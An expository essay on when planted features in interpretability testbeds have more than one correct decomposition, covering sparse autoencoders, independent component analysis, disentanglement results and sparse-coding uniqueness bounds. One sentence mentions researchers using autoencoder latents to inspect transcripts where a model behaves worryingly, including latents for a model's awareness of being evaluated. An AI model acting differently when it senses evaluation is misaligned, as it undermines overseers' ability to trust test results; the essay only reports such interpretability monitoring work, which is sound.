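# When planted features have more than one correct decomposition: what feature-recovery tests can certify

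## What does it mean to plant features, and how can another list be equally correct?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does from the numbers inside it. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and converts the result back into text. The list at one layer for one input is an *activation*. A list of 768 numbers is also a vector, an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions. Much of the field works from the hypothesis that each property the network represents, usually called a *feature*, has its own direction in the space, and that an activation is a sum of the directions for the features present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples of features.

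If the hypothesis holds, a method that extracts the directions from many activations lists what the network represents. To test such a method, researchers make up a list of directions, called the *planted* features, and generate artificial activations from it. They then run the method on those activations and compare its output with the list. This test works as long as the activations could have come from only one list. Sometimes several lists can produce the same activations, and then a method can return a correct list that differs from the planted one.

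### The generating equation

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, use the example of a sentence whose missing word is "burglary". To predict the word, the network combines a direction for "muddy footprint" with a direction for "broken window", and the activation is so much of the one plus so much of the other. With n features in all, the general form is

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i d_i$$

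x is the activation, d_i is the direction of feature i (usually with length 1), and the coefficient c_i is that feature's strength on this input. Most coefficients are zero on any one input. Chen and colleagues also require them to be non-negative, because the reverse of a feature's direction would often stand for a different or even contradictory concept. For many inputs, the activations are the columns of a matrix X, the directions are the columns of D, and the coefficients are the columns of C. The equation becomes X = DC, and D is called the *dictionary*.

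Researchers generally assume that n is larger than the number of dimensions, which they call *superposition*. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. Shi and colleagues work through the case of three directions at 120 degrees to one another. If only one feature is active and its coefficient is positive, a simple decoder that cuts off negative values recovers all three coefficients exactly. If all three are active at equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation x is zero, just as it would be with no feature active. Adding the same amount to all three coefficients never changes x, so knowing D is not always enough to work out C. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists conditions that would help, such as low overlap between every pair of directions.

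The most common tool for finding D is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, with x for the activation, it computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of f is a *latent*, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's decoder direction. The function σ sets negative values to zero (ReLU) or keeps only the k largest values (TopK). Training lowers the squared error between x and x̂, plus a penalty on codes with too much activity. In the standard version, the penalty is L1, the sum of the absolute coefficients. TopK versions need no penalty because σ already limits L0, the number of active latents. Neither the error nor the penalty refers to a true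 list of features, so training an SAE to rebuild activations accurately from few latents doesn't guarantee that those latents are the network's own features.

The hope matters in practice. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how its researchers select transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and look for the important active latents, including ones for distress or for a model's awareness that it is being evaluated.

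### Why researchers plant features

Nobody has the true list of features for a real language model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which presents a method for turning activations into readable text, acknowledges the same difficulty. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so an explanation of it can't be checked directly. A testbed avoids this problem because its builders plant the features themselves, which gives them a known list to check results against.

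SynthSAEBench, a large recent example by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, plants 16,384 features as random directions in 768 dimensions. For each artificial activation, a random process selects the active features, about 34 on average, and draws a non-negative strength for each. The process also imitates some of the structure of language. Certain features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of the 16,384 are arranged in trees, where a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE design that fails on data built to satisfy the hypothesis is unlikely to work on a real model.

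*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses planted lists for a second purpose, to judge the benchmarks that researchers apply to SAEs on real models. It checks whether an SAE's benchmark score rises with its recovery of the planted list. Both uses treat a mismatch with the list as a fault in the SAE. That is wrong when a second list is equally correct, and the error carries over to any benchmark that researchers validate this way.

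### An alternative always exists

The argument takes one line. Let A be any invertible n × n matrix, that is, any reversible mixing of n numbers. Then

$$X = DC = (DA^{-1})(AC)$$

The product on the right has a new dictionary, DA⁻¹, and new coefficients, AC, but gives exactly the same X. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, point out that in matrix factorisation generally, every invertible matrix turns a pair of factors that fits the data into another pair that fits equally well. More data does not remove the ambiguity, because the identity holds for any number of columns.

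If A only reorders the features, or stretches a direction while shrinking its coefficient to match, the new list describes the same features. Any other choice of A changes the directions themselves, and only an assumption about the coefficients can rule it out.

Suppose we plant two perpendicular directions in a plane, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), and draw their coefficients independently from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives e₁ = (0.707, 0.707) and e₂ = (−0.707, 0.707). The activation (3, 1) has coefficients 3 and 1 on the planted list and 2.83 and −1.41 on the rotated list, and both lists reproduce it. The rotated coefficients are also independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, so they meet every assumption that the planted ones met. The rotated list is therefore equally correct. But the cosine between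 any rotated direction and any planted one has absolute value 0.707, so a method that returned e₁ and e₂ would score only 0.707 out of 1 on a comparison of directions.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain the result by counting. Variances and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. In the plane there are three of these numbers, but D has four entries, so one number, the angle, remains free. In 768 dimensions with 768 Gaussian features, the same count leaves 294,528 angles free. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, states that the exception for Gaussian sources is real, not an artefact of the proofs.

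Other coefficients break the tie, and the same 45-degree turn shows how.

- *Independence.* Let each planted coefficient be +1 or −1 on the toss of a fair coin. On the turned list one coefficient is then zero exactly when the other is not. The two are no longer independent, so a designer who requires independence can reject the turned list.
- *Sparsity.* Let only one planted feature be active at a time. The activation (3, 0) needs one coefficient on the planted list and two on the turned one, 2.12 and −2.12. L0 goes from 1 to 2 and L1 from 3 to 4.24.
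- *Non-negativity.* The activation (3, 1) already has a negative coefficient on the turned list, which is enough to exclude it.

SynthSAEBench has sparse, non-negative coefficients, so this particular turn would break its assumptions. Other matrices A may still satisfy them, so the planted list may not be the only correct one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that correlated or hierarchical features can support substantively different decompositions, and SynthSAEBench plants both correlated and hierarchical features.

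### Equivalence classes

Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if different parameters always give different distributions of data. Hyvärinen and colleagues use a simulated coin as an example of a model that isn't identifiable. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads if the number is positive. Mean 1 with standard deviation 1 gives heads about 84 percent of the time, and so does mean 10 with standard deviation 10. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so with unlimited tosses we could recover that ratio exactly but still couldn't tell these two cases apart.

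We can treat dictionaries the same way. Under a fixed set of assumptions, take any two pairs that satisfy them, each consisting of a dictionary D and a distribution for the coefficients c. The pairs are equivalent if x = Dc has the same distribution under both. The *equivalence class* of the planted pair is the set of all pairs equivalent to it, and the planted features are *identifiable up to* that class. In the Gaussian example, the class includes a full circle of rotations. Stronger assumptions can shrink it to reorderings and rescalings, but it cannot get smaller unless the designer fixes an order and a scale by convention.

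So a class depends on both the data and the assumptions, and Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the model, regardless of the estimation method. Writers on SAEs don't always use the term this way. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if its *training* recovers the true dictionary and coefficients up to reordering and rescaling. This is a different requirement, because the data may determine the list even when the training objective doesn't favor it over other lists.

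### Three ways to be equally correct

"Equally correct" can therefore mean several things, and arguments about recovery tests go wrong when people slide from one to another.

1. *Equal in data.* The other list generates exactly the same data, and its coefficients satisfy every assumption the designer made. A surveyor on an open field can give a position as 3 km east and 1 km north, or can use axes turned by 45 degrees. If the positions scatter evenly in all directions, they favour neither pair of axes.
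2. *Equal in cost.* The other list rebuilds the data as well and costs the method's training objective no more. Suppose a shopkeeper knows only that a basket came to 6 euros, and guesses the smallest number of goods that would add up to it. Bread at 2 and cheese at 4 tie with coffee at 5 and an apple at 1. If the customer really bought three things, both guesses beat the truth.
3. *Equal up to grain.* The other list describes the same thing more coarsely or more finely. One animal shelter records five dogs, another records three golden retrievers and two poodles, and both have counted the same animals.

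Only equality in data gives an equivalence class in the strict sense. "Costs no more" and "is finer than" are not symmetric, so a list can stand in either relation to the planted one without the reverse being true.

Two decompositions can produce the same data but have different L1 penalties. Doubling the length of a decoder direction and halving its coefficient leaves the data unchanged but halves the L1 penalty on that coefficient. This rescaling changes only the notation, yet an SAE could repeat it indefinitely to lower its loss. This is one good reason to hold decoder directions to a fixed length, a habit that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes in practical implementations.

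The opposite case is more troublesome for testbeds. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) approximate the reconstruction loss by treating each planted feature as appearing alone, which is accurate when features are very sparse. They prove that this approximate loss is zero if and only if every planted direction passes through the encoder and decoder unchanged. An SAE with more latents than features can meet these conditions, one per planted feature, in many ways, some of which recover no planted direction. In their example with four planted directions, the learned directions are rotated away from all four, but the loss is still about zero.

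Their result is easy to reproduce by hand in the plane. We plant d₁ and d₂ as before, with non-negative coefficients, and give the SAE three ReLU latents, along e₁, e₂ and −e₂. When d₁ is active alone at strength 1, the latents along e₁ and −e₂ each take the value 0.707, and their contributions sum to (1, 0). The SAE also reconstructs d₂ and any mixture of the two perfectly. The cosine between each latent's direction and each planted direction is 0.707 in absolute value.

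Whether this alternative has the same loss as the planted list depends on the rest of the objective. If the loss measures only reconstruction, the two lists tie. With an added L1 penalty, the planted list does better on an input with one active feature, where its penalty is 1 and the turned list's is 1.41. The turned list does better when both features are active at strength 1, because it needs only the latent along e₁, for a penalty of 1.41, while the planted list's penalty is 2. So how often two features occur together can determine which list training favours. *From Approximation to Emergence* observes that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can recover two features that always occur together.

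Chen and colleagues define identifiability in a way that allows some differences in how finely dictionaries divide features. They accept another dictionary if its directions fall into separate groups, one per planted feature, and a non-negative combination of the directions in each group points almost exactly along the planted direction. An SAE can therefore split "dog" into breeds and still count as having found "dog". The other dictionary must have at least as many directions as the planted one, and a latent that merges two planted features does not qualify.

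Chen and colleagues' definition fits SynthSAEBench awkwardly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents for the benchmark's 16,384 features, reasonably arguing that SAEs on real language models are also narrower than the unknown true list. No dictionary of that size can satisfy the definition. It has to leave features out or describe some of them more coarsely, and the designer decides whether a coarser description counts as an error when choosing the score.

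Some lists that differ from the planted one are simply worse. Tang and colleagues also describe an SAE with two latents in which one responds to both planted features and the other never responds. Its output for either feature lies halfway between the two, and its loss is 1, compared with 0 for the planted list. Training can get stuck there because small changes to the encoder alone or to the decoder alone do not reduce the loss. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports what looks like a similar case at larger scale, with 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions. Three SAE designs recovered almost none of the features. They explained only 67 to 73 percent of the variance, so their dictionaries did not fit the data as well as the planted list. In one of the two versions of the experiment, a TopK SAE recovered nearly the whole list.

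## What does independent component analysis say can be recovered, and what can never be?

The 45-degree turn in the previous section produced a second, equally correct list because the planted coefficients were Gaussian. Most of what statisticians know about which other coefficients allow a second list comes from *independent component analysis* (ICA), the study of data mixed from statistically independent sources. Forré introduces ICA with the example of two loudspeakers playing different pieces of music in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different mixture of the two pieces, and the task is to recover both pieces from the recordings alone.

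### The linear model and Comon's theorem

In the notation of ICA, the recordings are

$$x = As$$

where s holds the sources and A is the *mixing matrix*. This is the generating equation for activations in other letters. The sources are the coefficients, and the columns of A are the planted directions. ICA adds the assumption that the sources are independent, so the value of one carries no information about the others.

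The order and scale of the sources cannot be recovered here either. Researchers usually set every variance to 1, but Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that this is only a convention and the real variances stay unknown. The convention still leaves the sign of each source undetermined.

Comon's 1994 theorem applies when A is square and invertible, the sources are independent and non-constant, and at most one source is Gaussian. Under these conditions, any other mixing matrix that produces the same data from independent sources has the form APΛ, where P reorders the columns of A and Λ rescales them.

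The proof uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. As *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) states it, two weighted sums of the same independent variables can be independent only if every variable that enters both is Gaussian. Suppose someone proposes a second list of independent sources. Each new source is a weighted sum of the old ones, and if all the sources have variance 1, the rows of weights are perpendicular. Two perpendicular rows cannot have exactly one position where both are non-zero, because their inner product would then be a single non-zero term. So two new sources that share any old source share at least two, all of which must be Gaussian. If at most one old source is Gaussian, no two new sources can share an old one, so each new source is an old one, perhaps with its sign flipped.

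We can also see directly why Gaussian sources fail. Two of them, with mean 0 and variance 1, have the joint density

$$p(s_1, s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}$$

The sum in the exponent is the squared distance from the origin, which rotation does not change. The density is therefore the same after any rotation, so the original axes cannot be identified from the data.

The damage stays local, though. By a more general theorem in Forré's notes, if a column of one valid mixing matrix is parallel to no column of another, its source must be Gaussian. So if a designer plants 100 features in 100 dimensions and gives ten of them Gaussian coefficients, the data still determine the other 90 directions. Only the ten can turn among themselves. (A variant called independent subspace analysis gives up single directions on purpose and recovers only blocks.)

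### How ICA finds the axes

Take two independent sources, each uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, which gives them variance 1. A plot of many samples fills a square. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

$$y_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{\sqrt 2}$$

The product y₁y₂ equals (s₂² − s₁²)/2, which averages to zero, so the new coordinates are uncorrelated. They are not independent, because the square stands on one corner in the new axes and the range of y₂ therefore depends on y₁. When y₁ is 0, y₂ can lie anywhere within ±2.45, but when y₁ is 2, it must lie within ±0.45.

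An algorithm needs a number that changes as it turns the axes, and a common choice is *excess kurtosis*:

$$\text{kurt}(s) = \frac{E[(s-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

It is 0 for a Gaussian variable and −1.2 for a uniform one. Forré gives the rule for a weighted sum of independent sources with variance 1, when the squared weights add up to 1:

$$\text{kurt}\Big(\sum_j w_j s_j\Big) = \sum_j w_j^4\, \text{kurt}(s_j)$$

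At 45 degrees both weights are 0.707 and the fourth power of each is 1/4, so the kurtosis of y₁ is −0.6. At 30 degrees it is −0.75, and it reaches −1.2 only on the original axes. An algorithm can therefore turn the axes until the kurtosis is as far from zero as possible. This rule matches the intuition behind the central limit theorem, that a sum of independent variables tends to look more Gaussian than its parts.

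Sparse features usually suit this search very well. Forré works out the case of a coefficient that takes the values a and −a with probability p each and is otherwise zero. Its excess kurtosis is (1 − 6p)/(2p), which is 97 for a feature active on 1 percent of inputs but exactly 0 for a feature active on a third of them. In the second case, a search on kurtosis can't find the axes, even though the data still determine them. Comon's theorem still applies because a coefficient with only three possible values is not Gaussian.

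### More sources than dimensions

Comon's theorem requires A to be square, but testbeds usually plant more features than the space has dimensions. Forré proves that the data still determine the number of sources and every direction, up to order and scale, if the sources are independent and non-Gaussian and no two directions are parallel. This holds for any number of sources, even with added Gaussian noise, and doesn't require sparsity. A testbed with 16,384 independent, non-Gaussian features in 768 dimensions would therefore have a single correct list of directions, provided the designer states independence as an assumption.

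The coefficients can stay ambiguous even when every direction is known, as with the three directions at 120 degrees.

The allowance for one Gaussian source also disappears. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, note that the familiar rule covers only cases with at most as many sources as observed dimensions, and they give an exact condition for the rest. An example in the plane shows how one Gaussian source can be too many. We plant three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with these coefficients:

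- on (1, 0), a coin toss worth +1 or −1
- on (0, 1), another coin toss plus Gaussian noise of variance 1
- on (1, 1), a Gaussian variable of variance 1

For the second list, we add Gaussian noise of variance 0.5 to the first coefficient, remove the noise from the second, and replace the direction (1, 1) with (0.71, 1.41). The Gaussian part of x has variances 1 and 2 and covariance 1 in both versions, so the two lists generate identical data. Each list has independent sources, exactly one of which is Gaussian, but their third directions differ by 18 degrees.

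Practical algorithms have further limits. *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) gives an algorithm that recovers the matrix ddᵀ for each direction d and needs these matrices to be linearly independent. This allows at most p(p+1)/2 sources in p dimensions. For p = 768, the limit is 295,296, well above 16,384.

Symmetry can be a worse obstacle. If the three directions at 120 degrees have independent uniform sources, the excess kurtosis of the data is −0.6 along every line through the origin, so a kurtosis search cannot distinguish one angle from another. Forré's theorem still guarantees a single answer, but an algorithm has to use moments of order six or higher to find it. *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (2026) studies rotation in equally spaced layouts like this.

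### Two ways to get the wrong independent sources

Testbeds mix their features linearly because the working hypothesis is that networks do too. Without linearity, much less can be recovered. Suppose x = f(s), where f can be any smooth, invertible function. If s₁ and s₂ are independent, then so are s₁³ and tanh s₂, so each source can be recovered at best on a distorted scale. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that when the samples are independent draws from one distribution, there are always solutions whose components are independent but still mix the true sources.

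Darmois had published one way of building such a solution in the early 1950s. It converts each coordinate into a rank.

1. Replace x₁ by u₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), the share of the data with a smaller first coordinate. This number is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace x₂ by u₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁), its rank among the points with the same first coordinate. Because u₂ is uniform whatever x₁ is, it is independent of u₁.
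3. Rank x₃ among the points that share both x₁ and x₂, and continue in this way to the last coordinate.

In the square standing on its corner, the sources (1, 0) produce the data point (0.71, −0.71). Darmois's method gives this point the ranks u₁ = 0.75 and u₂ = 0.30, and stretching these back to the range from −1.73 to 1.73 gives (0.86, −0.70). Over the whole data set, the stretched ranks are independent and uniform, like the planted sources, but their values are wrong. Linear ICA, which differs only in that it cannot bend the axes, would have returned the true values up to order and sign.

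The result also depends on arbitrary choices, such as which coordinate comes first. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) adds that the construction yields independent components even when the original sources were dependent. Independent outputs are therefore not evidence that a nonlinear method has found the real sources.

The other construction inserts a rotation into a correct solution. Gresele and colleagues write it as a chain of functions, and we can follow the same sources (1, 0) through it.

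1. Convert each source into its rank: (0.79, 0.50).
2. Find the Gaussian values with those ranks: (0.80, 0).
3. Rotate, here by 45 degrees: (0.57, −0.57).
4. Convert back to ranks, (0.71, 0.29), and from there to the original uniform distribution: (0.74, −0.74).

In the middle of the chain the sources are Gaussian, so the rotation leaves their distribution unchanged. The output then has exactly the distribution of the original sources, and adjusting f can compensate for the change. Any angle works, so there are infinitely many solutions. Knowing the true distribution of the sources in advance wouldn't rule any of them out.

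Machine learning researchers study the same problem as *disentanglement*, which means learning representations in which each number tracks one underlying factor. Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that disentanglement is impossible for arbitrary data without supervision or built-in preferences. For any model with independent factors, infinitely many others produce the same data distribution but thoroughly mix those factors. A method that uses only the data can't distinguish these models, so a representation that matches one is wrong for another. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) extends this negative result from independent factors to factors with any fixed distribution.

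*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) suggests that recovery may still be possible, because real data have structure that the theorem ignores and a model's own biases might lead it to the factors we want. That may well be true, but the result would then depend partly on those biases, and we would need a separate argument that they are the right ones.

### Three classes of allowed transformation

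Each known way to make the true factors recoverable adds an assumption and provides a particular guarantee. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) define the three usual guarantees. In each, the learned values are h(z), where z contains the true factors and h is a map from an allowed class. Their example is an electric circuit with temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V.

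- *Reordering and rescaling.* h(z) = PDz, where P reorders and D rescales. A method may return (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V).
- *Any affine map.* h(z) = Az + b, with A invertible. Each returned number may blend all four quantities, though together they lose no information.
- *Any elementwise nonlinear map.* Each returned number is a smooth, reversible function of one quantity, as in (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V).

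An affine guarantee is of little use for interpreting single features, because it permits every rotation of the planted features, including the 45-degree turn. An elementwise guarantee is much more useful, because each learned value still corresponds to one feature.

An **auxiliary variable** is something else we observe alongside each data point, such as a class label, the time it was recorded or the laboratory it came from. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* assumes that the distributions of the sources change with this variable while f stays the same. It builds this assumption into a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into random latent variables and reconstructs the data from them, to produce the *iVAE*, or identifiable variational autoencoder.

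Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch why extra groups of data help. Number the groups τ = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write the log-density of a data point in group τ as

$$\log p_\tau(x) = \sum_i \big[\, b_i(s_i) + \lambda_{\tau,i}\, q_i(s_i) \,\big] + \log |\det J(x)|$$

J is the matrix of derivatives of the unmixing function. The functions b_i and q_i are the same in all groups, and only the weights λ change. If we subtract the equation for group 0 from the others, the terms with b_i and J cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the q_i(s_i). Any two solutions must give the same sum in every group. With more groups than dimensions and enough variety in the weights, solving these linear equations shows that the q_i of one solution are a linear map of the q_i of the other.

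At this stage, the guarantee is to recover the q_i(s_i) up to an affine map, rather than the sources themselves. If the sources are also independent over the whole data set, linear ICA can undo the remaining linear mixing, so that each recovered component is a function of a single source. Sometimes that function isn't invertible. For instance, when the groups differ only in the variances of zero-mean Gaussian sources, q_i is the square, so the sign of each source is lost.

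*I Don't Need u* (2021) gives conditions that remove the blend in another way, including at least two functions q for every source. It also lists what an iVAE needs in practice, including unlimited data and training that reaches the global optimum, neither of which is guaranteed in a real training run. Another limitation is that, for general f, the number of groups usually has to grow in proportion to the number of sources, as Montagna (2025) observes in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*.

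**Time structure.** If the data form a time series, independent sources are also independent at every delay, so the value of one source now carries no information about another source five steps later. This adds many more constraints than Darmois's construction can satisfy. Hyvärinen and colleagues report that if the sources depend strongly enough on their own past and are far enough from Gaussian, each source is identifiable up to its own monotonic function, which preserves the ranking of its values or reverses it. In the linear model, time structure can replace the non-Gaussian assumption. A testbed that draws every activation afresh has no time structure, so these results don't apply to it.

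**Restricted function classes.** If f must be linear, Comon's theorem guarantees recovery up to reordering and rescaling. Milder restrictions, meant to allow some nonlinear functions, are hard to get right. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if the matrix of derivatives of f is orthogonal everywhere, f must be a rotation or reflection plus a shift, so this restriction excludes every nonlinear function. Gresele and colleagues require only that changing different sources moves x in perpendicular directions at each point. This excludes a large class of false solutions, but they don't prove that it excludes all of them.

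Under the **sparse mechanisms** assumption, each source influences only a few of the observed coordinates. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) keeps the sources independent, uses no auxiliary variable, and proves that the sources can be recovered up to reordering and a reversible map applied to each one separately. Further conditions make that map linear. This sparsity is a property of the mixing, not of how many features are active on an input. Planted features usually lack it, because a random direction in 768 dimensions has a non-zero entry in practically every coordinate.

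### Correlated and hierarchical features

All the guarantees for planted lists so far require independent features, so they don't cover feature trees like those in SynthSAEBench. If "dog" is active on half of the inputs and "golden retriever" on half of those, both at strength 1, their coefficients have a correlation of 0.58. Most ICA algorithms begin by making their outputs uncorrelated, so they can't return the planted coefficients however much data they get.

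An algorithm that merely preferred weakly correlated coefficients would also fail to recover the planted features. We can describe the same inputs with "golden retriever" and "any other dog" if the new golden retriever direction is the sum of the two planted directions. The coefficients in this description have a correlation of −0.33, which is closer to zero than the planted coefficients' 0.58.

If the designer drops the independence assumption without replacing it, recovery is guaranteed only up to an affine transformation. In *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures*, Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues (2026) write that no existing model could identify individual components under arbitrary dependence and arbitrary linear mixing, at least without time structure or interventions. Recent work looks for assumptions weaker than independence that are still enough to identify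 the components.

*Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) proves that *pairwise mean independence* is enough for recovery when the sources are sufficiently general. Under this condition, knowing one source doesn't change the average of any other, though it may change the spread. For example, two signals with independent random signs and a shared random magnitude meet the condition. Correlated features can't meet it. If "golden retriever" averages 0.5 when "dog" is active and 0 when it isn't, knowing "dog" changes the average of "golden retriever".

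Xu and colleagues allow any dependence at all, and even Gaussian components, but they need several data sets. Their model for data set τ is

$$x^{\tau} = A D^{\tau} z$$

The mixing matrix A and the distribution of the components z are the same in every data set, and the diagonal matrix D^τ rescales each component by its own factor. In the main example, the data sets are brain scans of different people whose brain regions work together in the same way but at different strengths.

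The rescaling shows where the true axes are. Doubling one true component stretches only one coordinate on the true axes, but on a rotated list it alters several coordinates and the correlations between them. With enough variety in the factors, covariances alone determine A up to reordering and rescaling. The components can then be recovered up to the same changes, though their signs may also flip from one data set to the next. These flips disappear if all the factors in each data set share a sign.

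The worst-case proof requires 70 data sets for five components and over 14 billion for 768. Xu and colleagues say that far fewer often suffice in practice, and their simulations support this. A testbed designer could easily imitate such data sets by generating the same features at different strengths. But the theorem requires A to have full column rank, so it doesn't cover testbeds with more features than dimensions.

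Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for nonlinear mixing. In *independently modulated component analysis*, the components can depend on one another as long as the form of the dependence doesn't change with the auxiliary variable.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish factors that are only correlated from factors that are completely determined by other factors. In their circuit example, temperature determines resistance, and current and resistance determine voltage, so the four quantities have only two degrees of freedom. A method that returned only temperature and current would keep all the information about all four.

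The same can happen in a planted tree. Let the coefficient of "dog" always be the sum of those of "golden retriever" and "other dog", and call the three directions d₁, d₂ and d₃. Then

$$(c_2 + c_3)\,d_1 + c_2 d_2 + c_3 d_3 = c_2\,(d_1 + d_2) + c_3\,(d_1 + d_3)$$

Two features now generate the same data as three. Without a further assumption, the data don't even determine how many features the designer planted.

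A small violation of the assumptions may do only a little harm. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove something similar in *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure*, but for a different assumption, that separate parts of an observation are independent given the latent variables. In their example of a chest X-ray, the disease affects several regions of the image, but so does how deeply the patient has breathed in, which may itself depend on the disease.

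If the violation is small enough, the latent variables remain identifiable as a group, up to a reversible map. For larger violations, Li and colleagues bound the error by an amount that grows with the violation. We learn little from this about single features, because a reversible map may blend them all. To recover the latent variables one by one, Li and colleagues still assume that the variables are independent and that their influence on the observations is sparse, and they have no approximate version of that result yet.

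## When does sparsity single out one dictionary?

The theorems of independent component analysis mostly don't cover features that depend on one another, as "golden retriever" depends on "dog". Sparsity limits how many features are active on one input, and a designer can impose that limit on dependent features too. Whether it leaves only one correct list of features depends on two problems that are easy to confuse. In *sparse coding*, we know the dictionary D and look for the coefficients behind each activation. In *dictionary learning*, we have only the activations and must find D as well. A recovery test requires dictionary learning, the harder problem, but often scores the coefficients too.

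### Codes for a known dictionary

A code is k-sparse if at most k of its coefficients are non-zero. Suppose two different k-sparse codes c and c′ give the same activation. Then D(c − c′) = 0, and c − c′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so some set of at most 2k directions is linearly dependent. The size of the smallest dependent set is the *spark* of D. If the spark is above 2k, every k-sparse code is therefore unique. If the spark is 2k or less, some weighted sum of at most 2k directions is zero, with weights that are not all zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives two different k-sparse codes for the same activation. A spark above 2k is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for uniqueness, provided that coefficients may have either sign.

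The three planar directions at 120 degrees have spark 3, because any two are independent and all three sum to zero. The spark condition therefore guarantees uniqueness only for codes with at most one active feature. With two, the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same activation, since d₁ + d₂ = −d₃. Requiring non-negative coefficients removes this collision. Codes for the same activation differ only by an equal amount in all three coefficients, so non-negative codes with at most two active features are unique. If all three features can be active, non-negative codes are no longer unique, because (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) both give zero activation. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can tell these two patterns apart if the designer allows both.

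Computing the spark of a large dictionary is intractable, so researchers often use a cruder number. The *mutual coherence* μ is the largest absolute cosine between two different directions. It gives a lower bound on the spark and hence a sufficient condition for unique codes:

$$\text{spark}(D) \ge 1 + \frac{1}{\mu}, \qquad k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

To see why, suppose m directions of length 1 are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero even though the weights are not all zero. The other m − 1 terms must cancel the term with the largest coefficient. Each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, so (m − 1)μ must be at least 1. For the three planar directions, μ is 0.5 and k must be below 1.5, which is the same limit the spark gives.

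*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives a looser condition, μ(k − 1) < 1, which guarantees only that any k directions are linearly independent. The planar directions satisfy it for k = 2, yet the coefficients (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) produce the same vector.

### What coherence can certify on a real benchmark

The coherence μ is the largest cosine between any two directions. For 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, as in SynthSAEBench, μ is close to 0.2, so the bound (1 + 1/μ)/2 is about 3 and certifies only 2 active features. If we instead set μ to the average cosine between a direction and its closest neighbour, about 0.15, the bound is 3.8 and certifies at most 3. The benchmark has about 34 active features.

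Spreading the directions more evenly wouldn't close the gap. The Welch bound, a lower limit on coherence that depends only on the number of directions and dimensions, is 0.035 here. Even a dictionary that reached this bound would have a certificate for at most 14 active features.

The codes can still be unique when the coherence argument fails to certify them. That argument assumes the worst case, in which every overlap is as large as μ and all of them add with the same sign. Random directions mostly overlap far less, and with both signs, so another argument may still prove uniqueness.

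If the feature directions are random vectors in 768 dimensions, any 768 of them are linearly independent with probability 1. The spark, which is the size of the smallest linearly dependent set, is therefore 769, so an activation has at most one code with 384 or fewer active features. This guarantee assumes exact activations and a known dictionary D. It does not extend to noisy activations, because linearly independent directions can still nearly cancel.

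The *restricted isometry property* covers noise as well. It requires that D roughly preserve the length of every sparse code:

$$(1-\delta)\,\|c\|^2 \le \|Dc\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\,\|c\|^2$$

If the restricted isometry property holds for all 2k-sparse codes with δ below 1, no nonzero 2k-sparse code gives a zero activation. The difference between two k-sparse codes is 2k-sparse, so two different k-sparse codes can't give the same activation. Similar activations must also have similar k-sparse codes. With δ = 0.5, two k-sparse codes whose activations are 0.1 apart are at most about 0.14 apart.

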